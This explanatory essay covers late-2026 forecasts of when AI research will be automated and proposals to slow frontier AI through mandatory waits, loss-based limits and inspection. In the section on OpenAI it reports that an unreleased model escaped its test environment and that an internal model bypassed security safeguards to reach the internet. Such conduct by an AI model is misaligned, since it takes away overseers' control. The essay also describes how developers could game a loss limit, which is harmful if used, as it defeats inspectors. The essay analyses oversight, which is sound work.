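Forecasting when AI research will be fully automated requires guessing how hard-to-find ideas, scarce chips and slow physical work will combine. The most detailed public attempt comes from the AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. The group published new forecasts in April, August and November 2026, and each time it moved its dates earlier. It assumes that nobody slows down on purpose, but by the end of November the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were both calling for limits.

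### How the AI Futures Project gets its dates

The group defines its first two milestones by what a company would choose:

- An automated coder exists when a leading AI company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.
- A superhuman AI researcher exists, roughly, when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without any AI.
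- Top-expert-dominating AI is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks.

A company could pass the first milestone while its engineers were still worth paying, as long as losing them would hurt the company less than losing the AI. But no company will ever have to choose between the two, so outsiders may argue for months about whether a milestone has passed.

The group's model forecasts when an automated coder will arrive, based on how fast effective compute is growing and how much of it an automated coder would require. Nobody knows how much would be required. At first the group estimated it from METR's time horizons, by guessing how long a task an AI must be able to complete before it can replace engineers.

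In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. One reason was that data from newer models suggested time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months instead of every 5.5. Kokotajlo also revised his judgement of how capable an automated coder would need to be. He had thought it would need to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person three years, but he cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. If time horizons double every four months, models would reach the lower threshold about six months sooner.

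The group had doubts about this method, because it is unclear whether *any* finite time horizon corresponds to an automated coder. So in August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other ways to set the requirement, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on coding uplift. A simple version of the uplift method assumes that the *extra* output from AI (uplift minus 1) grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months, and the uplift from an automated coder at 20. The extra output then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

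The date depends heavily on the starting value. The same calculation gives spring 2030 if the uplift in August was 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, and autumn 2027 if it was 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff. The group accepts that staff probably overestimate their uplift, but a constant bias would not change how fast the reported uplift grows.

The three methods gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. But each method sets only one number inside the same model, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between three separate forecasts. The forecasters still disagreed, with median dates for an automated coder of November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Brendan Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland). Lifland also gave a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070.

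### The November update

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply shortened their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. METR had estimated that the pace had doubled, mostly because of AI, and the group converted this to a 1.7-fold speedup from AI alone. Even in the fastest version of the group's August model, the chance of a speedup that large by November was below 4%.

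All the forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. Before the update, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast, a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028. That would already be superintelligence by the usual definition, though the group reserves the word for something more capable.

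They reached the 2027 date in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report, as an exponential | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how far AI has taken over its research tasks | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
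| Tom Davidson's simple model, if software alone can drive an explosion | some time in 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

The February date depends on AI's "research taste", or skill at choosing which experiments to run, because in a typical run of the filtered model, AI had already matched a median researcher's taste by September 2026. Claude Fable 5's weak result on the *TASTE* test of research proposals counts against that assumption. When the group also required the acceleration to have been just 1.2-fold in May, the model's date moved later.

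Lifland and colleagues call METR's report the biggest single influence on their forecasts, so their forecasts share its weaknesses. The main one is the guess that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up, which readers can't check because of the redactions. If the group had used METR's lower estimate of a 1.4-fold speed-up for all developers, with the same 80% share, AI's contribution would be only about 1.3-fold, much closer to what the August model predicted.

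Most of the methods that don't use METR's report use Anthropic's own figures. The uplift numbers come from its staff, and Claude rated how much of the research Claude does. If Anthropic is unusual, or if its figures about itself are too high, most rows in the table are wrong in the same direction. The update is good evidence that automated research could come soon, but the methods' agreement on 2027 adds less confidence than it seems to.

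### Other forecasts, and what they are about

Other forecasters have given dates for different events. Jack Clark's forecast is for AI that could build its own successor without human involvement. The forecasting group Sentinel gives a date for superhuman AI, which Nextgov/FCW reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* (November 2026). In a 2025 pilot survey, METR asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) whether AI progress would accelerate threefold by 2029. The economists Jones and Tonetti projected economic growth assuming AI continues the old pattern of automation.

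| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | probably in 2027 |
| Clark, May 2026 | AI able to build its own successor | over 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Sentinel, November 2026 | Superhuman AI | about 2028, previously 2031 |
| Experts in METR's pilot, 2025 | Threefold acceleration by 2029 | 20% |
| Superforecasters in METR's pilot, 2025 | Threefold acceleration by 2029 | 8% |
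| Jones and Tonetti, 2026 | US economic growth | only 2.5% a year by 2075 |

The event Clark forecast looks easier to achieve than a superhuman AI researcher, because an AI system might build its successor without people and still do it worse than the best human team would. Yet his date is later, so he was more cautious than the dates alone suggest. But he wrote six months before METR's assessment. He also expected a small model to train its own successor within a year or two, before a leading model did.

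The forecasts in METR's pilot now look low, because Anthropic's progress may already have doubled in speed and has three years left to triple. But one company's doubling is not yet the event they were forecasting, so neither group has been wrong so far.

The slowest forecast in the table is about the economy. It could be right even if AI does all AI research by 2028, provided that hospitals, building sites and factories change slowly. People who doubt an explosion in AI research itself tend to argue about mechanisms without giving dates, as Naam does when he estimates how much stronger the research loop must become, so their view is harder to test than the AI Futures Project's. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, so we will soon know whether it was right. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives a researcher's reasons for thinking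 the prediction will fail.

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in 2025, and 20 of them named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at leading AI companies. The company researchers may know more, since they see unreleased models, but they also chose to work at places that expect AI to transform the world. Most of the 182 people invited did not take part, so the sample may lean towards those who already took the idea seriously.

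### Why developers might slow down

Lifland and colleagues, who forecast the 2027 date, want an industry-wide pause because they think companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher that reliably does what people intend. Clark describes how errors could build up once AI trains its own successors. If a method for keeping AI safe is 99.9% accurate in each generation, its accuracy falls to about 95% after 50 generations and about 61% after 500. At today's pace, 500 generations would take centuries, but a fast research loop might get through them much sooner.

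In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive rejects a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks AI will bring great benefits and does not want authoritarian states to build it first, but he wants companies to slow down during the most dangerous period. His first essay, published in September, proposed outside evaluators with the same access as employees, joint control of the pace by governments and industry, and cooperation with China on safety while keeping export controls. The second, from 30 November, outlines a US law that would also require risk assessments, testing and audits.

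The most novel part would require a company that has trained a much more capable model to wait before using it to improve future models. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first, and a regulator could extend the wait. Anthropic is already trying a 14-day wait itself. Amodei argues that even this short wait prevents the fastest loop, in which a new model starts work on its successor as soon as its own training ends.

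In an explosion in the strict sense, the length of each round, which Ord calls the generation time, would have to shrink towards zero. A compulsory wait prevents this by limiting the number of rounds in a year, to at most 26 with a 14-day wait and at most four with a 90-day wait.

At present the 14-day wait slows development only slightly. If a round takes 12 weeks, the wait stretches it to 14, and the previous model can keep doing research in the meantime. The rule would matter far more if rounds shrank to a week or two, which is when people would most need the time. But the rule slows only the improvement that comes from new models. A company could still reduce the computing power its existing model needs, and so run more AI researchers on the same chips.

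Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company will use the time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. The company is also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. The transfers may slow its progress more than the delay does, because researchers can keep looking for better training methods while they wait for a run to start.

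OpenAI has slowed training in response to security failures. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. In September, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models because an internal model had bypassed security safeguards to reach the internet, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Pausing one model does not necessarily slow research as a whole, because other models can use the freed compute. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra, most of the freed compute went to other models.

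Hours after Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". The limits would loosen as confidence in safety methods grew, and companies would have to show stronger safeguards as their models passed each threshold. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026) notes that the plan is less detailed than Anthropic's and gives governments no role. Without an outside authority, each company would have to trust its rivals to observe the same limits.

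### What a common limit would measure

Developers need a common measure to set a shared limit. Compute is the easiest to count, but a limit on compute gets weaker as methods improve. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a company that never exceeds a fixed amount of training compute still triples its effective compute each year. In November Pachocki proposed using pretraining loss instead, so that developers could compare their models and base safety standards on the result. For example, companies might agree not to train a base model below a certain loss until they had met a given safety standard. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) was unsure that loss is the right measure but thought it much better than compute alone, because so much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

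Kaplan's publication of Anthropic's loss curve brings a common measure a little closer. But Anthropic also sees two problems with limiting pretraining, which *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarises. Companies would have a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, and they could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

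A limit on pretraining loss could miss large gains in capability. Lorica notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores 22 points apart. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, a company would need roughly 30 times as much effective compute to gain 22 points, yet none of that gain would have counted toward a limit on loss. Ivanov estimates that open models improve at about half the usual speed when loss stays fixed, which suggests that such a limit would slow progress but not stop it.

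A limit on how low a model's loss may go would also give companies a reason to do badly on the test, unlike an ordinary benchmark. A developer who knew which text the inspectors used could leave similar text out of the training data, keeping the measured loss above the limit while the model improved at everything else. Inspectors would therefore have to run the test themselves, using secret text varied enough that no company could avoid training on similar material.

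### Competition and verification

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He adds that they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay could therefore use up half of a three-month lead over an American rival. If only American companies obeyed a 90-day wait, and each wait set them back the full 90 days, two to four waits would use up a 6-to-12-month lead over China.

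Voluntary limits tend to fail because each company gains by racing while the others wait, and fears being the only one that waits. This is true even if every company would prefer that all of them slow down rather than race. A startup founder told Field and colleagues that "holding a model back is expensive", because companies must keep showing investors that revenue is growing. Constantin reports that one day before Amodei's essay, Google DeepMind, the third of the leading American developers, credited self-improvement for the latest jump in its Gemini models.

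Amodei answers that good practice spreads, because other companies become interested in adopting a safety measure when recruits say they chose Anthropic for it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a long-standing critic of the industry replies that Anthropic has to stay near the front for this to work well, which pushes its rivals to go faster too. Both effects are probably real. But copying a safety measure is much easier for a company than giving up months of progress, so Anthropic's example alone is more likely to lead rivals to adopt audits than to accept delays.

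The race with China is a weaker argument against slowing down than people often think. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to hold China back, such as tighter controls on chips, and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. A lead also does little good if a rival can steal the technology. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe for a superhuman AI researcher trained in the near future, and perhaps the model itself. If so, six weeks of security work might protect more of the lead than the delay would lose.

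A binding law would remove much of the incentive to race within the United States, but only if inspectors could tell whether companies obeyed it. To enforce the 14-day wait, inspectors would have to know when training ended, whether the model "advances the frontier", and which model did each piece of research afterwards. Companies could log which model did the research, since every agent runs on their own computers. The purpose of the research is harder to establish, because the rule covers work aimed at improving future models, and an agent that repairs a data pipeline may be helping customers, safety researchers and the next training run at once.

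The interviews suggest that inspectors would have to work inside the companies. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep AI that can do AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected them to release it. Rules that apply only at release would not cover the models kept internal. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic show that outsiders can inspect a company from inside, but also that the company can keep the most informative findings from the public. A regulator would need the right to see and report what METR had to leave out.

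Checking is even harder between countries. Large data centres are visible from space, and inspectors could estimate their size from the power they draw, but neither method can reliably show whether the chips are training a new model, testing research ideas or answering customers' questions. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes, but each government would learn only what the other chose to report.
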